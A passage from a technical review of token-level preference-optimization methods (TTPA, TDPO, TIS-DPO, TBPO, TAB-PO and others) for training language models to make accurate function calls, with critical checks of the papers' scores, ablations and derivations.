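Two of the printed scores don't match the scoring rule. The hotel call has only one argument, so a wrong value should lose two points and leave a score of 9/11, or 0.82. The printed 0.9 is close to 10/11, which would be right for a call with two arguments, one of them wrong, like our Texas call.

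The score of 0.18 for a wrong function name equals 2/11, although the name is worth only three points. One possible explanation is that no function called `search_hotel` exists, so the scorer has no schema for checking required parameters, valid names and types, which would leave only the two points for the value. The paper doesn't describe such a rule.

The example looks invented for illustration, because the sampling rule would produce "New York" only if the model were nearly undecided between Málaga and New York after reading a request that names Málaga twice.

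These discrepancies have limited effect because TTPA uses the scores only to choose the best candidate, which it then pairs with each of the others. In the hotel example, this gives four pairs, and any set of positive weights would give the same four because only the correct call has a perfect score.

The weights matter when every candidate contains an error. Suppose the model is sure of " Texas" but undecided between writing the number of days as `3` and as `"3"`. The candidate with `3` scores 10/11 and the one with `"3"` scores 8/11, so the Texas call with `3` becomes the chosen output. Huang and colleagues don't explain whether they discard such cases or add the reference call. They describe the weights as critical to performance, but set them from preliminary observations and tested no alternatives.

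TTPA samples at the token level, but its label and DPO loss cover a whole call. The label therefore doesn't isolate the mistake if the model writes something different after the changed token, or if TTPA changes two tokens at once. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, said the method "explicitly models token-level preferences", but the published version drops that phrase.

### Results for the 7-billion-parameter model

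Huang and colleagues evaluated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of tests before and after training. In BFCL's "simple" tests the model has one function available, and in the "multiple" tests it chooses among several. The "live" questions come from users.

| Test | Before | After TTPA |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench I1-instruction, average pass rate | 46.3% | 86.0% |
| ToolBench I1-tool, average pass rate | 51.5% | 83.2% |
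| BFCL simple | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| BFCL simple, live | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| BFCL multiple | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| BFCL multiple, live | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| BFCL relevance, live | 77.7% | 94.5% |
| In-house test, function name | 29.1% | 57.8% |
| In-house test, choice of parameters | 54.4% | 81.3% |
| In-house test, argument values | 46.3% | 74.2% |

The gains on ToolBench are very large. Each average covers six variants of the same test, such as versions with longer or shorter requests or extra functions to choose from. After training, the model did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 82.0% and 82.6%.

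Some of this gain probably has little to do with correcting wrong tokens. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.2% on the first set without this training, so Qwen started unusually low for its size. TTPA's sampling prompt has the model work through a task one call at a time and end by calling a `Finish` function. Practice with that routine could raise the pass rate even if the arguments didn't improve.

BFCL is a better test of individual calls, and the results on it are mixed. The model improved by 6.9 points on live questions with one function, became slightly worse when it had to choose among several, and barely changed on the simple questions, where it had little room to improve.

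The relevance result depends on very few questions. All the published scores on this test are multiples of 1/18, after rounding, so the model apparently went from 14 correct answers out of 18 to 17. The test only checks that the model makes a call when a suitable function exists, so a model that always makes a call would get full marks. Huang and colleagues report no scores for BFCL's companion test, in which the functions are unsuitable.

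That omission matters because TTPA's pairs always favour a call, which may have made models trained on them worse at declining unsuitable functions. Pötzsch and colleagues later saw this side effect when they trained Granite-4.1-3B, a small IBM model, on pairs from their dataset TOUMAII, in which the chosen output is also always a call. The model's relevance score rose from 13 to 14 out of 16, but its accuracy at declining unsuitable functions dropped from 76.0% to an average of 67.5%.

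The in-house test is the weakest evidence of the three. Huang and colleagues set aside a random tenth of their generated tasks, so the test shares its generator and function pool with the training data. It also uses the scoring mechanism that built the pairs. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models that generated the tasks, picked the reference function only 43.0% of the time, which suggests that many steps have more than one sensible next call. A model trained on the other nine tenths can learn which one the generator usually selects.

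To look for token-level changes, Huang and colleagues also counted how many different calls the sampling procedure produced per step, where the ideal is 1. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.80, and the maximum fell from 1.99 to 1.62. Training thus made the model's output less scattered, but the count doesn't measure correctness, since a model that writes " Texas" with complete certainty would also score 1.

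None of these results shows how much the preference pairs helped. Huang and colleagues describe the 3,895 tasks as data for SFT and the 8,550 pairs as data for DPO, but they list only one set of training settings and don't state whether SFT came first. If it did, SFT on the correct calls might account for much of the improvement. The other models in the comparison differ in their training data and often in their starting model. Huang and colleagues present TTPA as an improvement on training with whole-trajectory pairs, but none of the other models was trained on such pairs built from the same tasks.

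### The ablation

The published paper adds an experiment to the May 2025 version. The experiment uses a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to test the method without token-level sampling.

| BFCL test | TTPA | TTPA without token-level sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 85.5% | 79% |
| Simple, live | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Multiple | 84% | 78% |
| Multiple, live | 60.5% | 54.7% |
| Relevance, live | 88.8% | 94.4% |

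Token-level sampling scores higher on all four tests of correct calls, by about 6 points on three of them. On relevance, it gets 16 questions right instead of 17. On the simple test, which has 400 questions, the difference is 26 calls, probably too many to be explained by which questions BFCL happens to include. But two training runs of the same recipe can also differ, and Huang and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, report no repeated runs.

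The larger problem is that the paper doesn't describe what replaced token-level sampling. The second model may have had only SFT, in which case the table compares preference training with no preference training, and ordinary pairs might have worked just as well. Or it may have had DPO on complete calls that the model generated without intervention. That would be a fair test of token-level sampling, provided the number of pairs was the same.

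The table also lacks scores for the untrained model. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a different method, reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 87.0% on BFCL's multiple test, higher than either model in the ablation. The two papers' scores on this test seem comparable, since they differ by only half a point for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini. If Huang and colleagues started from the same 1.5B model, TTPA may have made it slightly worse at choosing among functions, and the version without token-level sampling may have made it much worse.

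Pötzsch and colleagues' experiment with ordinary pairs offers a rough comparison. Each run used up to 50,000 pairs, about six times as many as TTPA, and a loss that weighted DPO and SFT equally. Averaged over four runs, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.6% on live questions but slipped from 87.0% to 86.8% on expert-written ones, and the overall BFCL score fell from 37.8% to 37.0%. The rejected outputs came from six small models, the smallest of which often failed to produce any call, and a competent model learns little about arguments from a pair whose rejected output contains no call.

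That difference fits the idea that rejected calls should resemble the model's own near-misses, but the starting models and losses differ too. TOUMAII could support a cleaner test because each pair includes a score for how closely the rejected call matches the reference. The call with "USD" in place of "usd", for example, gets 0.79 out of 1. Someone could train one model on near-misses and another on gross failures, using the same requests and number of pairs. A third model trained on token-level samples would show whether TTPA's sampling does anything that careful selection can't.

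### The Tesco call

Huang and colleagues argue that BFCL understates their model's ability because its answer key is incomplete. Their main example is a request for the closest Tesco stores near Letterkenny, Ireland. The function requires a location and has optional parameters for the search radius (default 10 miles) and the maximum number of stores (default 5). The trained model gave the right location but set the radius to 5 and the maximum to 3. BFCL accepts a call only if it omits each optional parameter or sets it to its default, so it marked this call as wrong.

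TTPA argues that the call is valid because the function and the required argument are right. This is hard to accept for the radius, because the user never asked for a five-mile limit. If the nearest store is seven miles away, the default call finds it while the model's call returns nothing. The maximum of 3 is easier to defend, since "closest" doesn't imply any particular number, but the user still gets fewer stores than the service would normally return. BFCL's answer key omits valid calls elsewhere, but here it correctly excludes a restriction that the model made up. TTPA's own scorer also compares values with a reference and would presumably mark both numbers as wrong.

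The way TTPA builds requests may encourage this habit. The reference call in the hotel task specifies one adult and one room, but the request mentions neither. A model trained on many such calls could learn to fill in optional details nobody asked for.

Huang and colleagues also counted how many of the calls BFCL rejected on the 400 simple questions were valid in their view. They judged 9 of 18 rejected calls valid for their own model, and 13 of 31 for xLAM-7b-r, a rival model from another group. They then calculated the share of each model's valid calls that BFCL had rejected. The paper reports 2.3% for their own model, which matches 9 out of 391. It reports 1.825% for xLAM-7b-r, but the same calculation gives 13 out of 382, or 3.4%.

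Because of the error, the printed figures suggest that BFCL penalizes TTPA's model more than xLAM-7b-r, when the corrected figures suggest the opposite. If BFCL accepted all the disputed calls, TTPA's lead on this test would shrink from 3.25 points to 2.25. The paper doesn't state its criteria for judging a rejected call valid. If they were as loose as in the Tesco case, both counts are too high.

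No independent replication of TTPA seems to have appeared by December 2026, although later work such as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) cites it.

### Datasets that label parts of a call

No public preference dataset seems to mark the individual tokens of a function call as right or wrong. The closest is ToolPRM's dataset, which labels fields. Lin and colleagues had two small function-calling models answer requests from existing datasets, and a program compared each part of the output with the accepted answers. They replaced function and parameter names with random strings so that the models would rely on descriptions. The training set has 5.1 million labels.

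On the Texas call, the program would mark the function name and the `days` argument as right and the `city` argument as wrong. It would then mark the set of arguments, the call and the whole response as wrong. One label covers an argument's name and value together, so it wouldn't show that the name `city` was right and " Texas" was the mistake.

Lin and colleagues used these labels to train a judge, a separate model that predicts whether each part of a call is correct. They trained three versions on the same calls with different sets of labels and tested how accurately each judged whole responses.

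| Labels used in training | Accuracy on whole responses |
|---|---|
| Whole response only | 98.39% |
| All labels except those on single arguments | 99.06% |
| All labels | 99.38% |

The finest labels cut the judge's errors from about 1,060 to 410 on a test set of 66,049 responses. Only the labels changed, so this comparison is cleaner than any in the TTPA paper. It shows that finer labels help a model recognize wrong calls, but they may not help it write correct ones.

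The judge guides a search while another model writes the call. At each step the writer proposes several versions of the next part, the judge scores them, and the search keeps the best. The writer's weights don't change. Average BFCL accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.6% for a writer with 1.5 billion parameters, from 86.9% to 88.9% for one with 3 billion, and from 88.7% to 89.5% for one with 7 billion. When the coarsest judge picked among complete calls instead, accuracy was 83.9%, 86.0% and 87.4%, which is worse than no search for the two larger writers. The two setups differ in search method as well as labels, so the labels alone may not explain the gap between them.

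The same labels could supply preference pairs, though Lin and colleagues didn't try this. When two sampled calls are identical up to a field that only one gets right, the two versions of that field form a pair, much like a pair cut at the first divergence.

Yu and colleagues also label each argument value as right or wrong. They train a simple classifier to predict whether a value will be correct from the model's hidden vector just before the model writes it. The classifier ranks right values above wrong ones 98.6% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but is less accurate on other data. Training on the models' self-written examples, filtered with this classifier, raised the average share of exactly correct calls from 51.6% with the labelled examples alone to 59.6%. The filter averages the predictions for each call and discards calls with low averages, so wrong calls never serve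 as rejected outputs and these labels don't form preference pairs either.

Their work does suggest that such preferences would be most useful for teaching models to choose the right values. In a preliminary check of seven leading models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema, and the rest had wrong values.

Other work labels tokens for different purposes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses rules to sort a call's tokens by role, to estimate how uncertain the model is. These labels would identify " Texas" as part of an argument value without marking it as wrong. *ToolHACE* (2026) labels errors in the final answer that the model writes after its calls, marking passages that the function's results don't support. If a model looked up the forecast for Paris, Texas and reported it accurately, the labels would mark nothing.

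## Can token-level signals be derived from labels on whole responses?

Most preference datasets contain only a verdict on each pair of responses. Several methods use that verdict to estimate how much each token should count, and nearly all of them change the same part of the DPO loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, write that part in a general form. In the notation used so far, the token-weighted margin of a pair is

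$$m_a = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} a^w_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} a^l_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

where $a^w_t$ and $a^l_t$ are the weights of the chosen and rejected tokens at position $t$. The loss is still $-\ln\sigma(\beta m_a)$, and setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

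Training pushes a token with a weight of 3 three times as hard as a token with a weight of 1. The weight also multiplies $\beta$, which sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to the reference, so in theory the model has the least freedom to change the probabilities of the most important tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive and defend it as a guard against over-optimization. In practice the larger push probably matters more, because if the labels never contradict each other, no finite margin minimizes the loss and training keeps enlarging the margin.

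Unequal weights also change what happens to text that both calls share. Under DPO, the terms before the first divergence cancel. If a method gives `get_weather` a weight of 1.2 in the chosen call and 0.9 in the rejected one, a net weight of 0.3 remains, and training makes the name more likely, as a weak dose of SFT would. Something similar happens at the divergence itself. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens there, the update is

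$$a^w \nabla \ln p_w - a^l \nabla \ln p_l = (a^w - a^l)\,\nabla \ln p_w + a^l\,(\nabla \ln p_w - \nabla \ln p_l)$$

The part multiplied by $a^l$ is DPO's usual update, which changes only the logits of " France" and " Texas". The part multiplied by $a^w - a^l$ is an SFT update, which raises " France" and lowers every alternative, including " Ontario". If the rejected token has the larger weight, this second part changes sign and raises the other alternatives.

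### TDPO: a penalty on drift

An early token-level method leaves all the weights at 1. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that a model trained with DPO drifts away from the reference faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, measures the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the response:

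$$K(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The better of their two versions has the loss

$$\ell_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta m - \alpha\beta\,[K(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}(K(y_w))]\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training uses the value of $K(y_w)$ but computes no gradient through it. TDPO needs no extra model, only the full distributions at each position.

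The extra term does little to steer the model to the right city. In the erosion example, the reference gave " France", " Texas" and " Ontario" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If training moves these to 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18, the KL divergence at that position is 0.285. If training moves them to the eroded outcome of 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54, the divergence is 0.288, so the penalty is nearly the same whether the correct city gains or loses probability.

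With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, TDPO reached 67.3% accuracy relative to the preferred replies, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its replies were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 against DPO's 3.2. Variety is desirable in conversation, but it helps little in a function call where an argument, such as a city, has only one correct value.

### Scoring tokens by comparing two models

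TIS-DPO, SePO and TGDPO all rely on DPO's implicit token credit. They use the log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a token as an estimate of how much that token contributed.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, imagine an ideal dataset in which every token of a chosen response has the same expected reward, so that equal weights would be correct. They then use importance sampling, a standard way of correcting for samples drawn from the wrong distribution, to make up for the difference between real data and that ideal. The resulting weight is

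$$a_t = k \exp\left(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, L,\, U\right)\right)$$

where $\pi_+$ is a model that leans towards good responses, $\pi_-$ one that leans towards bad responses, and the clamp replaces values below $L$ or above $U$ with those limits. The published settings are $k = 1$, $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$, with $\mu = 1$ for chosen tokens and $-1$ for rejected ones. Chosen tokens can therefore have weights from 0.61 to 4.48, and rejected tokens from 0.22 to 1.65. The loss also contains a weighted form of TDPO's divergence term, but removing it made little difference.

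The two contrasting models can come from opposite prompts (for a "harmless" and a "harmful" assistant), from SFT on the chosen and rejected responses separately, or from two DPO runs, one with the labels swapped. The last option worked best. With it, Llama 2 7B gave safe replies to 96.7% of requests designed to elicit harmful answers, compared with 74.4% after DPO. TIS-DPO takes about three times as much computation per epoch as DPO because of the two extra models, but running DPO for three epochs raised its figure only to 79.8%. The results for the prompt-based version are hard to use because its scores for Llama 2 are the same as TDPO's on every measure except the win rate, and this looks like a copying error.

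Random weights reduced the share of safe replies to 21%, compared with 74.9% for equal weights. This drop may overstate the harm from poor estimates. The paper describes the random weights as numbers between $L$ and $U$, so about a quarter of them were negative if it used the settings above. A negative weight reverses the direction of training on its token, and the TIS-DPO formula never produces one.

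*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* takes a more drastic approach and drops most tokens altogether. Its method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model of about a billion parameters with DPO and scores each token by $\ln(\pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It keeps the 30% of chosen tokens with the highest scores, $S_w$, and the 30% of rejected tokens with the lowest, $S_l$. The larger model then trains on

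$$\ell_{\mathrm{SePO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\gamma}{|S_w|}\sum_{t \in S_w} \ln \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{\gamma}{|S_l|}\sum_{t \in S_l} \ln \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. This loss has no reference model and averages over tokens instead of adding them up, so SePO differs from DPO in more than the selection. SimPO, an existing method that also has these two features but keeps every token, is the fairer comparison. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult requests, Llama 2 7B Chat won 10.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 after SePO, 9.6% after SimPO and 8.5% after DPO.

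SePO's own sweep suggests that selecting tokens doesn't hurt performance but doesn't improve it either. On AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as judge, the 7B model's win rate rose until training covered half the tokens, then levelled off at about 14.7%. SePO also needs a good enough oracle. A 6.9-billion-parameter model reached about 14.8% on AlpacaEval with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle, but only about 5.7% with a 70-million-parameter one, barely above the 5.0% it scored before training.

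Selecting a fixed percentage of tokens works poorly for function calls. If two 30-token calls differed only in a one-token city name, SePO would still keep nine tokens from each. The other eight would be whichever tokens had the most extreme scores, even if they were braces.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, keep all the tokens and first run DPO in the ordinary way. The resulting model supplies a reward for each token,

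$$\hat r_t = \beta' \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta'$ is the $\beta$ of that earlier run. A second run, again starting from the reference model, uses the weights $a^w_t = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ and $a^l_t = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t$. A chosen token that DPO made more likely gets extra weight, as does a rejected token that DPO made less likely.

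In the derivation, the normalizing constants no longer cancel between the two responses. Zhu and colleagues drop them because they don't depend on the model being trained and so don't change the direction of the gradient for a given pair. But they affect the relative size of the gradients from different pairs, so the losses with and without them can have different minima over a whole dataset.

On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B Instruct achieved a win rate of 34.3% when trained with TGDPO, compared with 30.4% with DPO. When training continued until the loss levelled off, DPO's win rate fell to 17.9%, while TGDPO's stayed at 34.3%.

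The weights seem too close to 1 to have this effect. The main result used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta' = 0.01$. If the earlier run had doubled the probability of " France" from 0.40 to 0.80, the token's weight would be $1 + 0.5 \times 0.01 \times \ln 2 \approx 1.003$. A weight of 1.5 would require DPO to multiply a token's probability by $e^{100}$. Either the code scales the rewards differently from the published formula, or something other than the weights caused the difference between the two runs. Zhu and colleagues found nearly the same scores with rewards from a much weaker DPO model and took this as a sign of robustness, but the scores would also be similar if the weights hardly mattered.

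### Scores from gradients and attention

Two other methods avoid training a second model. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces TI-DPO, which uses gradient attribution to estimate how sensitive the model's output is to each token. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute a raw importance score for each token from the gradients.
2. Normalize the scores and mix them with a bell curve over positions to get the weights.
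3. Compute the weighted DPO loss.
4. Add $\gamma$ times a triplet loss, $\max(0, \Delta + \alpha)$, where $\Delta$ compares a response's log-ratios with those of a better and a worse one.

The paper proves that TI-DPO's expected loss is lower than DPO's, under assumptions that include a strictly convex objective. But the objective for training a language model is not convex, and because the two methods use different losses, a lower value for one doesn't imply better outputs. The bell curve also suits function calls poorly, since arguments can come in any order and the decisive value can be anywhere.

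AttentionPO, proposed by Huang, Li and colleagues, has the model judge each pair of responses before training on it. The prompt contains the request and both responses, and the model must answer with a single token, "A" or "B". AttentionPO then measures the last layer's attention from that answer to each response token, meaning how strongly the model uses each token when it produces the answer. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two values for each token. It then normalizes these averages into weights that add up to the number of tokens in each response, as they do in DPO. This requires two extra forward passes per pair.

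For chat data, the tokens with the most weight look sensible and include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and pieces of negations such as "doesn". But some tokens receive a lot of attention for reasons unrelated to meaning. In one model, the first token of a response received 12.6% of the attention on average, so AttentionPO resets that token's weight to the average. In a function call, the first token is usually the opening brace. No one seems to have checked whether other braces and quotation marks attract attention in the same way.

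Huang, Li and colleagues also tried asking the model to rate each token's importance from 1 to 5. It couldn't reliably reproduce the list of tokens, so they had it divide the response into parts and rate those. They still had to discard about five sixths of the data. The resulting model scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.1% for AttentionPO, but scored lower than AttentionPO on the other tests. This might be easier with function calls, since a parser can divide a call into fields without mistakes.

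### Would the weights find the city?

TIS-DPO and TD-DPO find important tokens in very different ways. TD-DPO compares the text of the chosen and rejected responses, repeatedly extracting the longest stretch they have in common. It gives rejected tokens a weight of 0.5 inside these shared stretches and 2 outside them, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. In the weather pair, " Texas" gets 2 and every other token of the rejected call gets 0.5.

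In TIS-DPO, suppose $\pi_+$ gives " France" a probability of 0.80 and " Texas" 0.10, and $\pi_-$ gives them 0.10 and 0.80. The log-ratios are 2.08 and −2.08, which are clamped to 1.5 and −0.5. " France" then has a weight of 4.48 and " Texas" 1.65. Both models give the closing braces probabilities close to 1, so the braces have log-ratios close to 0 and weights close to 1.

The table shows the resulting push on each logit after "Paris,", when the starting probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It also shows the weights of two harmless parts of the rejected call.

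| | DPO | TIS-DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on " France" | +1 | +3.35 | +1.40 |
| Push on " Texas" | −1 | −2.64 | −1.65 |
| Push on " Ontario" | 0 | −0.71 | +0.25 |
| Weight of `3` after " Texas" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the rejected call's closing braces | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both rules give the city more weight than the punctuation. TIS-DPO raises the city's weight and leaves the punctuation's unchanged, while TD-DPO also lowers the punctuation's weight. The rules have opposite effects on other candidates for the city, such as " Ontario". TIS-DPO puts a heavier weight on the chosen city, which makes the other candidates less likely and works against likelihood erosion. TD-DPO puts a heavier weight on the rejected city, which makes them more likely. On the text before the city, however, TD-DPO leaves a net weight of 0.5 in favour of the chosen call, so it reinforces `get_weather`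 and the opening braces.

The rules differ more when the rejected call omits an argument. Suppose it leaves out `days` and closes the arguments after the city. If each punctuation mark is its own token, every token in the rejected call also occurs in the chosen one, so TD-DPO counts them all as shared and gives the premature closing brace a weight of 0.5. TIS-DPO can identify the brace as the error if training on other rejected calls has made $\pi_-$ likely to close the arguments too early, because $\pi_+$ will give a comma higher probability there.

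The order of the keys doesn't change what a call does, but it can change the weights TD-DPO assigns. If the rejected call puts `days` before `city`, matching the longest shared stretches leaves `"days": 3,` unmatched, so it gets a weight of 2, the same as " Texas". Key order would not affect TIS-DPO's weights if both contrasting models had seen it equally often, but those weights are biased by position. Liu, Bai and colleagues found that the average weight rises towards the end of long responses, whether chosen or rejected, and a call ends with closing braces.

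### Do these methods have a token-level preference model?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenRatio* that methods such as TDPO and TIS-DPO are less token-level than they sound. Both still assume that a judge compares the total rewards of two complete responses. They redistribute that one comparison over the tokens, but the loss does not require the model to make the best choice at each position. The same objection applies to any method that only fills in the weights of $m_a$, because the loss still depends on a single sum.

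Their alternative, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate comparison at every position:

$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y_{w,t}) - S(s^l_t, y_{l,t})\big)$$

where $s^w_t$ and $s^l_t$ are the prompt plus the text so far in each response, and $S$ scores a token in its context. One version, TBPO-Q, uses the total reward expected after writing the token. The other, TBPO-A, uses the token's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the model's average choice there. The loss averages over positions up to the length of the shorter response.

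After the two responses first diverge, the tokens being compared follow different texts, and one of those texts may already be unlikely to lead to a good response, whichever token comes next. TBPO therefore includes a correction that depends only on the two preceding texts. TBPO-Q learns this correction with a small extra network on top of the model, and TBPO-A estimates it from the KL divergence between the trained and reference models.

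This works well on the weather pair. Before the city, each comparison is between a token and itself, so it has no effect. At the city, the contexts are identical, so the correction vanishes and leaves a comparison of " France" with " Texas", much like the pair cut at the first divergence. After the city, a perfect correction would attribute the whole difference to the city and, unlike DPO, would not adjust the `3`.

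Aligning tokens by position is fragile, though. If the wrong city takes two tokens instead of one, every later comparison is off by one, and the method compares a quotation mark with half a city name. If the rejected call omits `days` and is therefore shorter, the comparison stops before the end of the chosen call, so the method doesn't train on some tokens of the missing argument.

A deeper problem is that TokenRatio's probabilities of preferring each of two responses should add up to 1 but can fall far short. TokenRatio defines the probability of preferring one response to another as the product of the probabilities at each position, and a token compared with itself has a probability of 0.5. If twelve shared tokens precede the city, the probability of preferring the French call is at most $0.5^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096, however bad the Texan call is. The probability of the opposite preference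 has the same limit. This affects the derivation more than the training, since the loss averages over positions and never computes the product. But it means TBPO has a token-level loss without a consistent account of how people or programs label whole calls.

TBPO also uses no more information than competing methods. It derives all its comparisons from a single label per pair of responses, and no one has judged the individual tokens.

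### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from chat, summarization, sentiment and safety tasks, usually with another language model as judge. None of the results in this section comes from function calls, so they don't show that token weights make calls more accurate. The table gives one result comparing each method with DPO.

| Method | Extra work beyond DPO | Test | DPO | Method |
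|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Full token distributions | Accuracy relative to preferred replies in dialogue | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TIS-DPO | Two more trained models | Safe replies to harmful requests | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| SePO | A small oracle model | Arena-Hard, Llama 2 7B Chat | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| TGDPO | An earlier DPO run | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| AttentionPO | Two forward passes per pair | AlpacaEval, corrected for length, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 60.8% |
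| TD-DPO | A text comparison | Replies that don't give in to a child's error or evasion, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| TBPO-A | A correction at each position | Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests, Llama 3 8B | 66.2% | 70.5% |

Each figure comes from the paper that proposed the method, and papers proposing rival methods report weaker results. On the same AlpacaEval measure, Huang, Li and colleagues measured 37.7% for TDPO and 35.4% for TI-DPO. The untrained model scored 33.6%, so both methods improved it only slightly, and both were far behind DPO. The comparison may be unfair to TDPO and TI-DPO because, unlike DPO and most of the other methods, they did not use settings that earlier researchers had tuned. AttentionPO beat DPO in only five of eight comparisons, which covered two models and four measures.

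GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with answers that are either right or wrong, is the closest of these tests to function calling. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues used it to test two models after training them on general chat preferences.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.9% | 74.2% |
| TDPO | 28.7% | 75.1% |
| TIS-DPO | 34.4% | 75.1% |
| TBPO-Q | 39.3% | 78.9% |
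| TBPO-A | 39.0% | 79.2% |

The standard errors are a little over one point. TIS-DPO, which did very well on safety, is indistinguishable from DPO here, and TDPO is clearly worse on one model. TBPO gains four to five points on both models, the best evidence in this group that finer credit assignment can improve exact answers. But SePO came out ahead of its rivals in only 40% of comparisons in the small mathematics and coding categories of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The SePO paper suggests that training on scattered tokens disrupts the logic of a solution.

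TD-DPO was tested on dialogue with autistic children, but its data resemble function-call pairs more closely than the data in the other experiments, because the replies are short and the chosen and rejected versions differ by small edits. The DPO and TD-DPO models were trained on the same 912 pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weighting. TD-DPO beat DPO by 5.5 to 9.9 points on three models, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

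DPO also made the model worse at stopping. On Qwen2.5-7B, it nearly doubled the average reply length, from 9.5 tokens after SFT to 17.8, quadrupled repetition, and lowered the probability of the end marker at the point where the reference reply ended. TD-DPO kept replies at 7.8 tokens with little repetition. In a function call, a model that fails to stop can add unrequested arguments or text that the parser rejects.

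The best setting gave shared tokens full weight in the chosen response and half weight in the rejected one, which leaves the small SFT-like push on shared text described above. Scores fell as the weight on shared tokens approached zero, and a variant that removed their gradients from both responses also did worse than TD-DPO.

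## Do finer preferences help on other machine-readable outputs?

JSON records and computer programs resemble function calls more than chat replies do. Software can check them, and one wrong token can ruin an otherwise correct output. Several methods that treat parts of an output unequally have beaten DPO on such tasks, some by wide margins. Most of these methods also give the model extra training on correct outputs, as SFT does, which may explain much of the gain.

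### Rejected records from the model's own confusions

Fodeh and colleagues designed TAB-PO for models that read a text and write JSON records about it. They tested it on two datasets. PV-Miner, their own dataset, contains messages between patients and clinics. Each record quotes a passage (the span) and gives it one of 8 broad labels and one of 26 finer ones. SciERC, an older public dataset, contains scientific texts. The model lists the technical terms in each text with their types, the relations between terms, and the mentions that refer to the same thing.

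Each rejected output is a copy of the correct records with a small edit that leaves the JSON valid. TAB-PO uses four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example from the paper | Similar mistake in a function call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | "Thank you for letting me know" counts as a sign-off instead of gratitude | " Texas" in place of " France" |
| Wrong link | Parsing is used for GraphParser, instead of the reverse | `n` and `k` swapped |
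| Missing record | No record for the sign-off "Best wishes" | No `days` argument |
| Extra record | "No worries" also counts as a remark on social circumstances | An optional argument nobody asked for |

Wrong links occur only in SciERC, because PV-Miner's records don't refer to one another.

Fodeh and colleagues choose realistic wrong labels by running the SFT model on held-out texts, counting which labels it confuses, and drawing wrong labels in proportion to those counts. If the model mislabels thanks as a sign-off four times as often as it mislabels thanks as a greeting, the rejected outputs contain the first mistake four times as often. In the first version of the paper, 40% of the pairs came instead from labels that human annotators had disputed. That version also uses more pairs with a missing record if the model overlooks records, and more with an extra record if it invents them.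 A developer could do the same for a model that makes too few or too many function calls.

### A term that restores uncertain tokens

TAB-PO's basic loss is ordinary DPO plus a second term for correct tokens that the model is unsure of. Let $G$ be the set of positions in the chosen output where the current probability of the correct token is below a threshold $\tau$. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{TAB}} = -\ln\sigma(\beta m) - \frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} \ln \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

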